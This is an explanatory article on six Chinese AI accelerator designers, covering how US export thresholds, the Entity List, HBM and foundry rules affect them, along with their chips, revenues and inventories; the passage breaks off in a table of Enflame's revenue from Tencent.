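# Chinese GPU and AI accelerator makers under US export controls

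## The six companies and the US rules that reach them

Hygon, Moore Threads, Biren, MetaX, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX are Chinese companies that design AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The most common kind of accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the American company Nvidia dominates that market. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for sales of Nvidia's strongest chips to China. The six companies compete with larger Chinese suppliers, such as Huawei, to meet the demand that Nvidia can't fill as a result. The controls also affect the six themselves, because none of them owns a chip factory, and the factories, memory makers and software companies they would like to buy from nearly all depend on American technology.

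The US Commerce Department has put three of the six companies on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send listed organisations items covered by US export rules. Some entries are marked footnote 4, which extends the licence requirement to certain foreign-made goods. In the table, DCU is Hygon's name for its GPU-like accelerators, and the STAR Market is the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies.

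| Company | Founded | Founders came from | Stock listing | Main AI accelerators | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | 2014 | Sugon (supercomputers) | STAR Market, 2022 | DCU, Shensuan series | Added June 2019; footnote 4 since October 2022 |
| Moore Threads | 2020 | Nvidia | STAR Market, December 2025 | MTT S5000 | Added October 2023, footnote 4 |
| Biren | 2019 | SenseTime (AI software) | Hong Kong, January 2026 | BR106, BR166 | Added October 2023, footnote 4 |
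| MetaX | 2020 | AMD | STAR Market, December 2025 | C500, C600 | Not in the 2019 or 2023 listings |
| Enflame | 2018 | AMD | STAR Market application accepted January 2026 | S60, L600 | Not in the 2019 or 2023 listings |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 2015 | Oracle | Hong Kong, January 2026 | TianGai series | Not in the 2019 or 2023 listings |

Four of the six companies went public within about five weeks. Economist Dong Peng, quoted in *China's AI chip sector charges ahead* (Ma, 2026), attributed the rush to state demand for self-reliance and the market opportunity created by US limits on Nvidia.

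The Entity List has changed little recently. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) counted 82 additions in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October, then none in the first half of 2026. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) treats the halt as a sharp break with earlier policy. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) names seven more companies that the Commerce Department added in November 2026. All seven are in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and none is among the six chip designers.

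### What a chip designer has to buy

A chip designer without factories produces files that describe the chip. Its engineers create them with design software, and Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA supply nearly all of the leading products. A foundry, which manufactures chips designed by other companies, then prints the circuit onto silicon wafers and cuts them into dies. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry, and SMIC is the most advanced in China. Finally, a packaging company mounts the die next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which determines how fast data can reach the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the HBM market.

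A different US rule applies to each of these purchases. Performance thresholds and a due-diligence rule limit what a foreign foundry may make for a Chinese customer, and the due-diligence rule also covers packaging companies. A separate control has covered HBM since December 2024. If the designer uses SMIC instead, the finished chip never has to cross a border, so the United States restricts the manufacturing equipment that SMIC can import. For a company off the Entity List, the controls on design software are the loosest of the four. Since August 2022 they have mainly covered tools for a newer transistor type than 7-nanometre chips use, although the United States briefly required licences for much more design software between May and July 2025.

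### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, released the first chip thresholds on 7 October 2022. They use a measure called total processing performance, which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The main threshold is 4,800.

Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is above the threshold. The chip can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second, and 624 × 8 is also 4,992. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the score by quoting a different number format.

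The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met a performance threshold and had fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links without reducing computing performance and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. The research group Epoch AI estimates that these two models made up about 20% of Nvidia's AI chip revenue through late 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap on 17 October 2023. The revision dropped link speed as a criterion, kept the performance threshold and added a second test for performance density, according to the agency's *BIS updated public information page on export controls* (2022), which it later extended to cover the 2023 rules.

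Density is total processing performance divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. A chip scoring 1,600 or more now falls under the strictest control if its density is at least 5.92. The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04. If a designer cut the A100 in half and sold two smaller chips, each would score only 2,496, well under 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04 and the rule would still apply. A designer can avoid this by making the chip slower for its size, and some of the designs that MetaX, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX sell show signs of that choice.

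There is also a less strict band, starting at 2,400 for most chips, where an exporter can notify BIS and learn within 25 days whether it needs a licence. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, scores 2,368, just below that band, but the US government still cut off H20 sales in April 2025.

The thresholds matter to Chinese designers largely because they also cover chips made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made chip is subject to US export rules if it exceeds the thresholds and American technology went into producing it. TSMC's factories run on American equipment and software, so if a Shanghai designer asks TSMC to make a chip as fast as the A100, TSMC needs a US licence to ship it to Shanghai, even though no American company sells anything in the transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*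 (2023) sets a presumption of denial for such licences where the destination is China.

That reasoning applies regardless of who designed the chip. Once its chip is fast enough, MetaX, which BIS left out of the 2023 listing, faces the same obstacle as Biren, which BIS included.

On paper, the licence requirement also covers overseas subsidiaries. Since October 2023 it has applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company takes delivery. Doubts about how this works in practice led two US senators to ask in June 2026 for tighter foundry rules, to stop TSMC and its competitors making AI chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) notes that BIS had already said sales to such subsidiaries need a licence.

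### Memory and the foundry rule

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to HBM. A stack needs a licence for China if its bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area, and every HBM generation then in production exceeded that. Korean suppliers fall under the control for the same reason TSMC does. The rule covers memory sold as a separate part, while an accelerator with HBM already inside it falls under the accelerator rules. In early 2025, Nvidia could therefore still ship H20s to China with 96 gigabytes of HBM in each, while a Chinese designer could not import the same memory for its own processor.

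BIS issued the foundry rule in January 2025 in response to an enforcement failure. Dies that TSMC had made for a Chinese company called Sophgo had turned up in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators. A performance threshold is hard to apply at a foundry because the foundry sees a circuit layout and has to take the customer's word for much of the rest. The rule therefore treats any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better as a restricted AI chip until someone shows otherwise.

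*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes three ways to show that a chip is not restricted. The designer could be approved or authorised under the US rules, the foundry could verify the chip itself, or one of 24 approved packaging companies could confirm that the finished chip had fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion. The A100 has about 54 billion, so the limit excluded comparable data-centre GPUs but allowed phone processors and smaller accelerators.

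It is less clear how strictly anyone applied this rule during its first year and a half. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, from August 2026, reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS says the announcement concerned a different measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips. BIS's account is probably the better guide to the law. Still, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, wrote to the administration that the announcement had left it unclear whether TSMC still had to do the checks for some customers outside China.

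On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry presumption and made it harder to rebut. Designers located in China, or with an ultimate parent there, can now rebut the presumption only through approved or authorised status. Verification by the foundry or by a packaging company no longer counts. Designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also lose these two verification options, a change 이 interprets as aimed at Chinese money behind Southeast Asian shell companies.

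The first effects seem to have come within days. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes a halt that could affect chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. If the report is accurate, the presumption is stopping much more than AI accelerators.

As of December 2026, the 2023 thresholds, the HBM control and the tightened foundry presumption all apply together. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips also keeps its worldwide reach. The November rule also restricts the renting of Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which Chinese AI developers had relied on. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will give companies with Chinese headquarters access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance.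 That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s, a small cluster by the standards of a leading lab. The rule helps the six designers by pushing customers towards domestic chips, but in the same month it takes away routes to making those chips.

### What an Entity List entry adds

The thresholds already stop fast chips for every Chinese designer, so a listing adds restrictions on everything else. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) listed 13 companies in the Biren and Moore Threads groups and requires a licence to supply them with any item subject to US export rules, again with a presumption of denial. These items include design software, test equipment and ordinary components that an unlisted company can buy freely.

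Like the foreign direct product rule for fast chips, footnote 4 extends US controls to foreign-made goods produced with American technology. It applies when a listed company is a party to the deal, and it sets no minimum performance for semiconductors. TSMC would therefore need a licence to make even a modest graphics chip for Moore Threads, one far below the 4,800 threshold and with few transistors. MetaX could have ordered the same chip without a licence, at least until November 2026, provided it passed the foundry checks.

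BIS said it listed the companies in 2023 because they develop advanced computing chips, which can be used for weapons development and surveillance. That reason does not explain why BIS left out MetaX, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX, which do the same work. The interagency committee that runs the list could add them by majority vote, but removing a company requires a unanimous vote.

The Entity List restricts what a listed company may receive, but an American firm may still buy a Biren accelerator without breaching the list's rules. Being on the list does not freeze a company's assets or prevent it from going public, and Biren and Moore Threads both went public after they were added. The rules' wording also covers transfers within China, which on its face would include a Chinese foundry using American machines to make chips for a listed customer, but the United States has little ability to police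 a sale between two Chinese companies.

A listing does not automatically extend to subsidiaries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not named. BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) would extend the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities. BIS suspended this September 2025 rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

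### Comparing chips in H100-equivalents

The output of six companies with a dozen products can be added up in H100-equivalents (H100e), a commonly used unit. A chip's H100e value is its peak 8-bit throughput divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The export threshold of 4,800 corresponds to 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 0.3 H100e. Throughput figures here are for dense arithmetic and are half those Nvidia often advertises. The Nvidia chips below serve as reference points.

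| Nvidia chip | Peak 8-bit throughput (trillion operations per second) | H100e | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B300 | about 4,500 | about 2.3 | 288 | 8.0 |

The B300 runs about 10% faster in Nvidia's large rack systems.

H100e works reasonably well as a measure for pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a model, where the processor's arithmetic speed is usually the limit. It is a poor measure for inference, the everyday running of a finished model, because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each new word or word fragment. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, an H100 can read all 70 gigabytes about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times. For a single user, the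 H20 is therefore nearly a fifth faster, although it rates only 0.15 H100e.

The advantage shrinks as more users share the chip, because the chip can then read the parameters once for many requests, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. By the same rough calculation, which ignores the memory each conversation takes up, this happens at about 37 simultaneous requests on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. A Chinese accelerator with a low H100e score could therefore still be useful for inference if its designer can get fast enough memory, which the December 2024 rule restricts.

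## Biren, Moore Threads and Hygon after the Entity List

Biren, Moore Threads and Hygon are all still in business, and their sales are growing quickly in 2026. The restrictions seem to have hurt them mainly by limiting chip performance and tying up cash in supplies. Each company was at a different stage when it was restricted. Biren had designed a rival to Nvidia's H100 but had sold almost nothing, Moore Threads was selling graphics cards, and Hygon held a licence to an American processor design that it could keep using.

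### Biren

Biren announced its first large chip, the BR100, in August 2022. TSMC manufactured the chip, which had 77 billion transistors. Biren put its peak speed at about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which would make it roughly equal to one H100. Biren claimed at the time that it was "setting a new record in global computing power" (Fortune, *AI chip designer Biren's shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong*, 2026). Customers don't appear to have bought the BR100 in any quantity. Biren's entire revenue for 2022 was 0.5 million yuan, all of it from agency fees.

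The US set its first chip thresholds two months after Biren announced the BR100. A chip with the BR100's claimed speed scores about 16,000 on the US performance measure, more than three times the limit, and TSMC suspended all production for Biren that October. Biren then reportedly altered the chip to process less data so that it would fall outside the rule. This could have worked under the original rule, which included a test for link speed. But BIS dropped that test on 17 October 2023, the same day it put Biren on the Entity List.

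TSMC halted work for Biren a year before Biren was added to the Entity List, although The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO* attributes the loss of TSMC to the listing. The listing probably changed little for the BR100, because the export-control thresholds would have blocked the chip anyway. It mattered more for any slower chip that Biren might have ordered from TSMC, and for Biren's access to American design software and components.

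Before its stock market debut, Biren warned investors that being on the Entity List restricts which goods, software and technologies it can buy, but it didn't estimate the financial impact. Its accounts provide some indirect evidence, showing that research spending fell from 1,018 million yuan in 2022 to 827 million in 2024. Xu Lingjie, a co-founder, left after Biren was added to the Entity List. Chinese state-linked investors covered part of the funding shortfall, including a group backed by the Guangzhou government that pledged $280 million in late 2023.

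The chips Biren sells now are newer than the BR100. Caixin Global's *Cash-hungry China AI companies turn to Hong Kong listings* (2025) counts three, all launched between 2023 and 2025. The main product is the BR106, and the faster BR166 puts two BR106 dies in one package. Both are probably weaker than the BR100, though it's hard to say by how much. The business reviews in Biren's last two results announcements give no throughput or memory bandwidth for either chip and cite no outside tests, so they don't provide enough information for a reliable H100e figure.

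A successor, the BR20X, is due in 2026. It will have dedicated circuits for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point arithmetic, according to Biren Technology's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. As of mid-2026, Biren still described its next generation as on track for launch.

Biren has disclosed somewhat more about how customers use its current chips. It has delivered a cluster of 2,048 accelerators with optical links, along with several clusters of around a thousand. Biren Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) also reports that several AI developers used thousand-accelerator clusters to complete pre-training and reinforcement learning of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Biren claims the same accuracy as "industry incumbent products" and better speed, but it names no model, customer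 or competing chip, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

Biren's revenue rose from 62 million yuan in 2023 to 337 million in 2024 and 1,035 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it reached 1,236 million yuan (about $184 million), up from 59 million a year earlier. The company lost 377 million yuan in those six months. Its January 2026 listing in Hong Kong raised about 5.6 billion yuan after costs, and a further share sale in July raised HK$7.04 billion.

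Some of that growth reflects a general shortage. Demand for AI computing in China rose 417% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, while supply rose 128%, according to figures from a state research academy reported by Caixin Global. Rising sales during such a shortage are weak evidence that a chip is competitive with Nvidia's.

### Moore Threads

Zhang Jianzhong, who had run Nvidia's business in China, founded Moore Threads in 2020. Its first products, released in 2022, were mostly graphics cards for desktop computers, with a version for servers. They were made on a 12-nanometre process, probably at TSMC. The MTT S80, a card for gamers, performed 14.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second, for a score of about 460 on the US measure, less than a tenth of the threshold.

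The listing hurt Moore Threads more than Biren, relative to what each was selling. Footnote 4 cut off access to foreign foundries even for slow chips.

Seven of the 13 organisations in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Additions* (2023) carry Biren's name, and three carry Moore Threads'. Moore Threads' prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), discloses stakes in two more, Light Cloud and Superburning Semiconductor. It also lists seven wholly owned subsidiaries, including one in Wuxi, whose names don't appear in the 2023 notice. The suspended rule on affiliates would cover all seven if it returns in January 2027.

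Moore Threads tells investors that the listing limits its purchases of American materials and its purchase or use of design tools and intellectual property that contain American technology. It says it has adjusted its supply chain and that switching suppliers may add costs, but like Biren, it does not estimate them. It warns that in an extreme case, further restrictions could greatly reduce its revenue.

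Moore Threads' main product is now the MTT S5000, a data-centre accelerator. The company advertises up to 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 80 gigabytes of memory and 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. On those figures, the S5000 equals about 0.5 H100e and has a little under half the H100's memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H20 has less than a third of the S5000's peak arithmetic speed but two and a half times its memory bandwidth, so the H20 should be faster when serving a single user.

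Moore Threads claims that the S5000's computing efficiency matches that of top foreign chips (Cao, 2026, *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges*), which is more than its own specifications support. "Efficiency" could mean the share of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, in which case the claim might be true even of a much slower chip. The company offered no independent measurement with the claim.

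Moore Threads sells some of its S5000s in complete clusters under the name KUAE. *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (Chi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, repeats the company's claim of several breakthroughs in training Chinese models on Chinese chips, but does not name the models or give the number of accelerators used.

A better-documented case is RoboBrain 2.5, a robotics model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The academy trained one version on about a thousand S5000s and another on Nvidia hardware. Moore Threads reported that the training losses, which measure prediction error, differed by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the chip and its software calculate correctly over a long run. It doesn't show how fast the S5000 is, because a slower cluster can reach the same loss by running longer. The model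 is also small, at about 8 billion parameters.

Moore Threads' sales have risen steeply since it was added to the Entity List, from about 124 million yuan in 2023 to 438 million in 2024. First-half revenue in 2026 was 1.74 billion yuan, more than in the whole of 2025. *摩尔线程第三季度扭亏，季度末存货超过前三季度营收* (郑, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of 1.55 billion yuan, nearly 19 times that of the same quarter in 2025 and 55% more than in the previous quarter.

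The company also made a quarterly net profit of 49 million yuan. In its prospectus, it had expected no annual profit before 2027. Net profit for the first nine months of 2026 was 38 million yuan, but excluding one-off items, the company lost 131 million, so the underlying business is close to breaking even.

Moore Threads' cash position looks much worse than its profit. Operations used 3.31 billion yuan over the nine months, slightly more than the company's revenue of 3.29 billion. Inventories grew by 152% to 3.36 billion yuan, also more than revenue. Advance payments to suppliers rose by 45% to 2.60 billion, and the amount customers owed more than doubled to 0.99 billion. The company's cash balance fell by 41% to 5.39 billion yuan, less than a year after its share sale raised about 7.6 billion.

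### Hygon

Hygon began in 2016 by forming two joint ventures with the American chipmaker AMD, which agreed to license its Zen 1 processor design for $293 million. AMD owned 51% of one venture and 30% of the other, and GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, was to make the chips. The first product, a server processor called Dhyana, reached the Chinese market in 2018. Dhyana was a general-purpose central processing unit (CPU), so Hygon wasn't yet competing with Nvidia.

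BIS listed Hygon and the joint ventures in June 2019. AMD could no longer license newer designs to them, and the venture that handled manufacturing could no longer order from GlobalFoundries. But Hygon kept the Zen 1 technology it already had and continued to develop it. The company therefore had a working product compatible with most existing server software, and an income that neither Biren nor Moore Threads had when the United States listed them.

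The software for Hygon's AI accelerators, called DCUs, is compatible with ROCm, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA platform. Most AI software was first written for CUDA, but developers had already adapted PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building AI models, to ROCm, so Hygon could build on that work. A team that trained an image model on Hygon's K100 accelerator found that the compatibility has limits.

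The JuZhou Team's *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives the K100's peak speed as 196 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 63% of the A100's and about a fifth of the H100's. If the chip doubles its speed at 8 bits, as is usual, it equals about 0.2 H100e. Its score on the US measure would be about 3,100, below the main threshold. These figures are based on specifications rather than measured performance. A Chinese broker's note, *摩尔线程、沐曦股份 IPO 首发成功* (2025), likewise places Hygon's chips well behind Nvidia's H200.

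The team lists the K100 with 64 gigabytes of HBM3 memory and a bandwidth of 896 gigabytes per second, which is odd because a single HBM3 stack can deliver about 819 gigabytes per second and 64 gigabytes would take several stacks. The bandwidth looks more like that of ordinary graphics memory, which the US control on HBM doesn't cover. Either way, the K100 can read its memory only about a quarter as fast as an H100.

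Hygon's total revenue and profit are a poor guide to how many DCUs it sells, because they combine CPUs and DCUs, and the CPU business is larger. Ge (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, reports revenue of about 15 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, up 57.6%, and net profit of about 2.8 billion yuan, up 45.1%. If DCUs brought in 22% of that revenue, Hygon's accelerator business would be about as large as the whole of Moore Threads, but the true share could be well above or below 22%.

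### Training JuZhou 1.0 on 224 Hygon accelerators

JuZhou 1.0 is a model that turns Chinese text into images and is small enough to run on a phone. Its main network has 385 million parameters. The JuZhou Team trained it on 224 K100 accelerators, spread across 56 servers with four each. At 16-bit precision, the cluster's peak throughput is equal to that of about 44 H100s.

The model first trained for 30,000 steps on low-resolution images, then for 150,000 steps on 9 million pairs of images and Chinese captions as the resolution rose to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The last stage used 160 of the accelerators to reduce the number of steps needed to generate an image from 28 to four.

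The software needed substantial repairs first. The team had to update the hardware vendor's version of PyTorch to support current training libraries. Some basic operations then gave slightly different numerical results than expected. Others ran forwards but not backwards, which made training impossible because a model learns by working backwards from its errors to calculate how each parameter should change. Engineers from Sugon, the supercomputer company behind Hygon, helped patch the operations. The team then checked the calculated changes from end to end and rewrote some of the slowest parts for the K100.

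The other difficulty was communication between the 56 servers, which slowed training. Each of the 224 accelerators held a copy of the model and worked on its own batch of images, but after every step they all had to combine their results before any could continue. The team reduced the delay with InfiniBand, a fast networking technology that lets one machine write directly into another's memory. The team also calculated reusable text and image data in advance so the cluster wouldn't have to repeat the work.

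JuZhou's small size made this problem easier than it would be for a large language model. At 16 bits per parameter, each accelerator shares less than 1 gigabyte of results per step. For models with hundreds of billions of parameters, accelerators have to share far more data, and engineers must also split the model itself between them.

The finished model scored 0.70 on GenEval, a test of how well images match their prompts, against 0.55 for SDXL, a larger and older model. That score reflects the model's design and training data as well as the hardware. The claim to have avoided Nvidia applies only to training, since the team ran the evaluation on Nvidia V100s. Nvidia is also the leading supplier of InfiniBand equipment. The run shows that a DCU cluster can train a modest image model from start to finish. It is weaker evidence of speed, because the team describes the cluster's throughput as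 high without comparing it with a similar run on Nvidia chips.

### Are the companies stockpiling against supply risk?

Like Moore Threads, some other Chinese chipmakers hold large inventories. The table compares Moore Threads with Biren, Hygon and Cambricon, a larger Chinese accelerator company that is also on the Entity List. The last column shows inventories divided by average monthly revenue in 2026 up to the date shown.

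| Company | Date | Inventories (billion yuan) | Increase in 2026 | Months of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren | End of June 2026 | 1.21 | 28% | 5.9 |
| Moore Threads | End of September 2026 | 3.36 | 152% | 9.2 |
| Hygon | End of September 2026 | 8.9 | 39% | 5.3 |
| Cambricon | End of September 2026 | 11.67 | 136% | 11.0 |

Two of the companies give supply as a reason. Biren Technology says that its inventories and advance payments help ensure "supply chain security", and those payments more than tripled in six months to 1.53 billion yuan. Ge attributes Hygon's increase to strategic stockpiling, which helped turn an operating cash inflow of 2.3 billion yuan a year earlier into an outflow of 2.4 billion. Part of that swing occurred because Hygon had started the year with about 2 billion yuan in advance payments from customers and has since delivered nearly everything they had paid for.

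The case is less clear for Moore Threads. The company says in its prospectus that changes in its internal and external environment require it to order early and pay deposits. It dates the rise in these payments to 2023, the year it was added to the Entity List, but also attributes it to rapid growth. Most of the increase came in 2024, when advance payments rose from 76 million yuan to 567 million and annual revenue more than tripled.

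Growth alone could explain much of the 2026 stockpile too. Companies record inventories at cost, so it is better to compare them with the cost of goods sold than with revenue. In the first half of 2026 that cost was about 43% of revenue. If the ratio held, Moore Threads sold goods that cost roughly 0.67 billion yuan in the third quarter, and its stock would last five quarters at that pace. But if sales kept growing by 55% a quarter, the stock would last a little over two quarters, which isn't excessive for a company that must order chips months in advance.

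Moore Threads also held more inventory than it sold in a year at the end of 2022, 2023 and 2024, when its business was much smaller. Weak sales of older graphics cards may have been part of the reason then. Unsold accelerators seem a less likely explanation in 2026, because accelerators are scarce.

The stockpile is probably partly a response to supply risk, since a company on the Entity List has few alternatives if it loses a supplier. It could also be ordinary preparation for growth, and we can't distinguish the two from the totals alone. A breakdown into memory, unfinished chips and completed accelerators would help, because a company worried about supply would mostly hold the parts that are hardest to replace.

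## MetaX, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX

MetaX, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX still appear to be off the Entity List after the November 2026 additions. In the draft prospectus it filed in April 2026, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书（申报稿）*, Enflame warns investors about trade friction but, unlike Moore Threads in its prospectus, does not mention being placed on the Entity List among its main risks.

Because these companies stayed off the list, they could use foreign foundries for longer than Moore Threads could, but only for chips slow enough to stay under the US thresholds. MetaX could use a foreign foundry for its main product until about November 2024. Enflame may have kept some access into 2026, and it is unclear how long Iluvatar kept its access.

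### MetaX

MetaX tested its first AI training chip, the C500, in June 2023. The chip uses a 7-nanometre process and performs 15 trillion 32-bit operations per second, about three-quarters of the rate of Nvidia's A100. AI models mostly use shorter numbers, which chips process in separate, faster circuits. On the A100, those circuits perform 16-bit operations 16 times as fast as the ordinary circuits perform 32-bit ones. If the C500 has the same ratio, it performs about 240 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 0.24 H100e.

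On that estimate, the C500 scores about 3,840 on the US measure. This is below the main threshold of 4,800 but inside the less strict band that BIS created in October 2023, so TSMC could no longer ship it freely. Reuters reported in June 2024, citing unnamed sources, that MetaX had responded by sending TSMC a weakened design called the C280 in late 2023, and that it had run out of C500s by early 2024. To stay below the band, the C280 would have had to be no faster than about 0.15 H100e, the level of Nvidia's H20.

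Even this route seems to have closed within a year. According to an AI-generated timeline attached to Caixin's *Chinese GPU Maker MetaX Doubles Revenue Amid Push for Domestic Chips* (2026), a US ban ended new production orders for the C500 series in November 2024. The date is plausible, because Reuters reported that month that the US government had ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made on 7-nanometre or better processes. It is odd that MetaX could still order C500s by then, unless the "C500 series" included weakened versions.

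MetaX then went about 18 months without a replacement in volume production, but Caixin puts its C-series sales at 33,600 units in 2025, up 147%. MetaX must therefore have ordered many chips before the cut-off. Its inventories also nearly doubled that year, to 1.5 billion yuan, which probably includes parts for the next chip.

That chip, the C600, entered volume production in May 2026. 金融界's *沐曦股份首款全国产工艺GPU芯片曦云C600正式量产，公司二季度单季盈利* (2026), an AI-generated summary of company statements, describes a Chinese supply chain covering design, manufacturing, packaging and software, but its description omits memory. 中财网's *沐曦股份C600量产在即 GPU国产替代加速落地* (2026), which draws on brokers' research, reports that the C600 uses HBM3e, a recent generation of HBM that Chinese designers can no longer freely import. MetaX may be using memory it bought earlier or may have found another source, but without further evidence,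 "all-Chinese" probably shouldn't be read as including the memory.

The brokers compare the C600 with Nvidia's H200. Both chips use HBM3e memory and support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and MetaX aims to match the H200's 900-gigabyte-per-second links between chips. Up to 64 C600s can connect directly to one another. These features don't show how fast the C600 calculates. Nvidia's H20, for example, has links as fast as the H200's but less than a sixth of its arithmetic speed. Any H100e figure for the C600 would therefore be a guess.

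MetaX sells mainly to customers outside the internet industry, such as state-backed computing centres and telecom operators. Its C600 has passed a Chinese security assessment that should help the company win orders from government, energy and finance. MetaX has nearly finished designing a successor, the C700, and plans to mass-produce it in 2027. It also wants to sell shares in Hong Kong to pay for new GPUs and supply chain investments (Chen, 2026, *China’s Nvidia challenger MetaX eyes Hong Kong share sale*).

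MetaX's net profit for 2026 is a poor guide to its chip business. RFID世界网's *国产GPU三季报暴增1773%* (2026) gives revenue of 2.82 billion yuan for the first nine months, up 128%, and net profit of 639 million. Without one-off items, the profit was 259 million. The difference is larger within the year:

| MetaX, 2026 (million yuan) | Revenue | Net profit | Profit without one-off items |
|---|---|---|---|
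| First half | 1,324 | 612 | about −49 |
| Third quarter | 1,500 | 27 | 308 |
| Nine months | 2,824 | 639 | 259 |

Investments that rose in value and then fell back would produce this pattern. The business itself lost a little money in the first half, then made a profit of about 20% of revenue in the third quarter, after the C600 went on sale.

### Enflame

Enflame makes specialized AI accelerators rather than GPUs. A modern Nvidia GPU combines general-purpose units, which can run many kinds of parallel calculation, with special circuits for AI. Enflame gives less of the chip to general-purpose units and more to the operations that AI models use most. Engineers call this a domain-specific architecture, and Huawei, Cambricon and Google also use this approach. Enflame argues that it gets more AI work out of the same chip area and electricity.

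The risk is that AI models change after a chip's design is fixed. Enflame designed its second-generation chips for older image and language models. The chips had too little computing power and memory for the large language models that came to dominate the market in 2023, and software couldn't compensate. Enflame wrote down its stock of these chips by 126 million yuan.

Enflame's third-generation S60, an inference card, entered volume production in June 2024. It uses GDDR6, an ordinary graphics memory, instead of HBM. The newer L600 handles both training and inference, adds 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and was about to enter volume production in April 2026. Enflame's *审核问询函之回复报告* (2026), a reply to questions from the Shanghai exchange, gives detailed specifications for Nvidia and AMD chips but describes the S60 and L600 only as leading in China, which isn't enough to calculate an H100e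 figure for either.

Enflame sold 66,000 accelerator cards and modules in 2025, about twice as many as MetaX's C-series. But it earned only about 13,000 yuan for each, while MetaX's revenue averaged nearly 49,000 yuan per C-series unit. Enflame's cards are therefore probably much less powerful on average, and unit counts alone exaggerate how much computing it supplies.

Enflame seems to have kept access to foreign manufacturing for longer than MetaX did. Reuters reported that both companies sent TSMC weakened designs in late 2023. In April 2026 Enflame told the exchange that it depended on overseas suppliers for some key materials and services, but faced no restrictions in buying what it needed for its main product. It did not name the foundry, so this is only indirect evidence that a foreign one was still making the S60.

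Enflame's spending plans also suggest that it relied on a foreign foundry. It intended to put 3.3 billion yuan of the 6 billion it hoped to raise into joint development with Chinese manufacturers, including an accelerator made on an advanced Chinese process. In April it still described an entirely Chinese supply chain as something to explore. If Enflame was relying on a foreign foundry, the November 2026 rule probably ended that, unless the company can obtain authorised status from the US government.

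#### Dependence on Tencent

Tencent, the company behind WeChat, is Enflame's largest customer and a major investor. It invested 5.1 billion yuan in the company over five funding rounds, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Enflame wins IPO approval* (2026). Enflame's prospectus gives Tencent's share of revenue, including cards that Tencent buys through server makers. The yuan amounts below are calculated from those shares.

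| Year | Enflame's revenue (million yuan) | Tencent's share | From Tencent (million yuan) | From everyone else (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 301 | 33.34% | 100 | 201 |
| 2024 | 722 | 37.77% | 273 | 450 |
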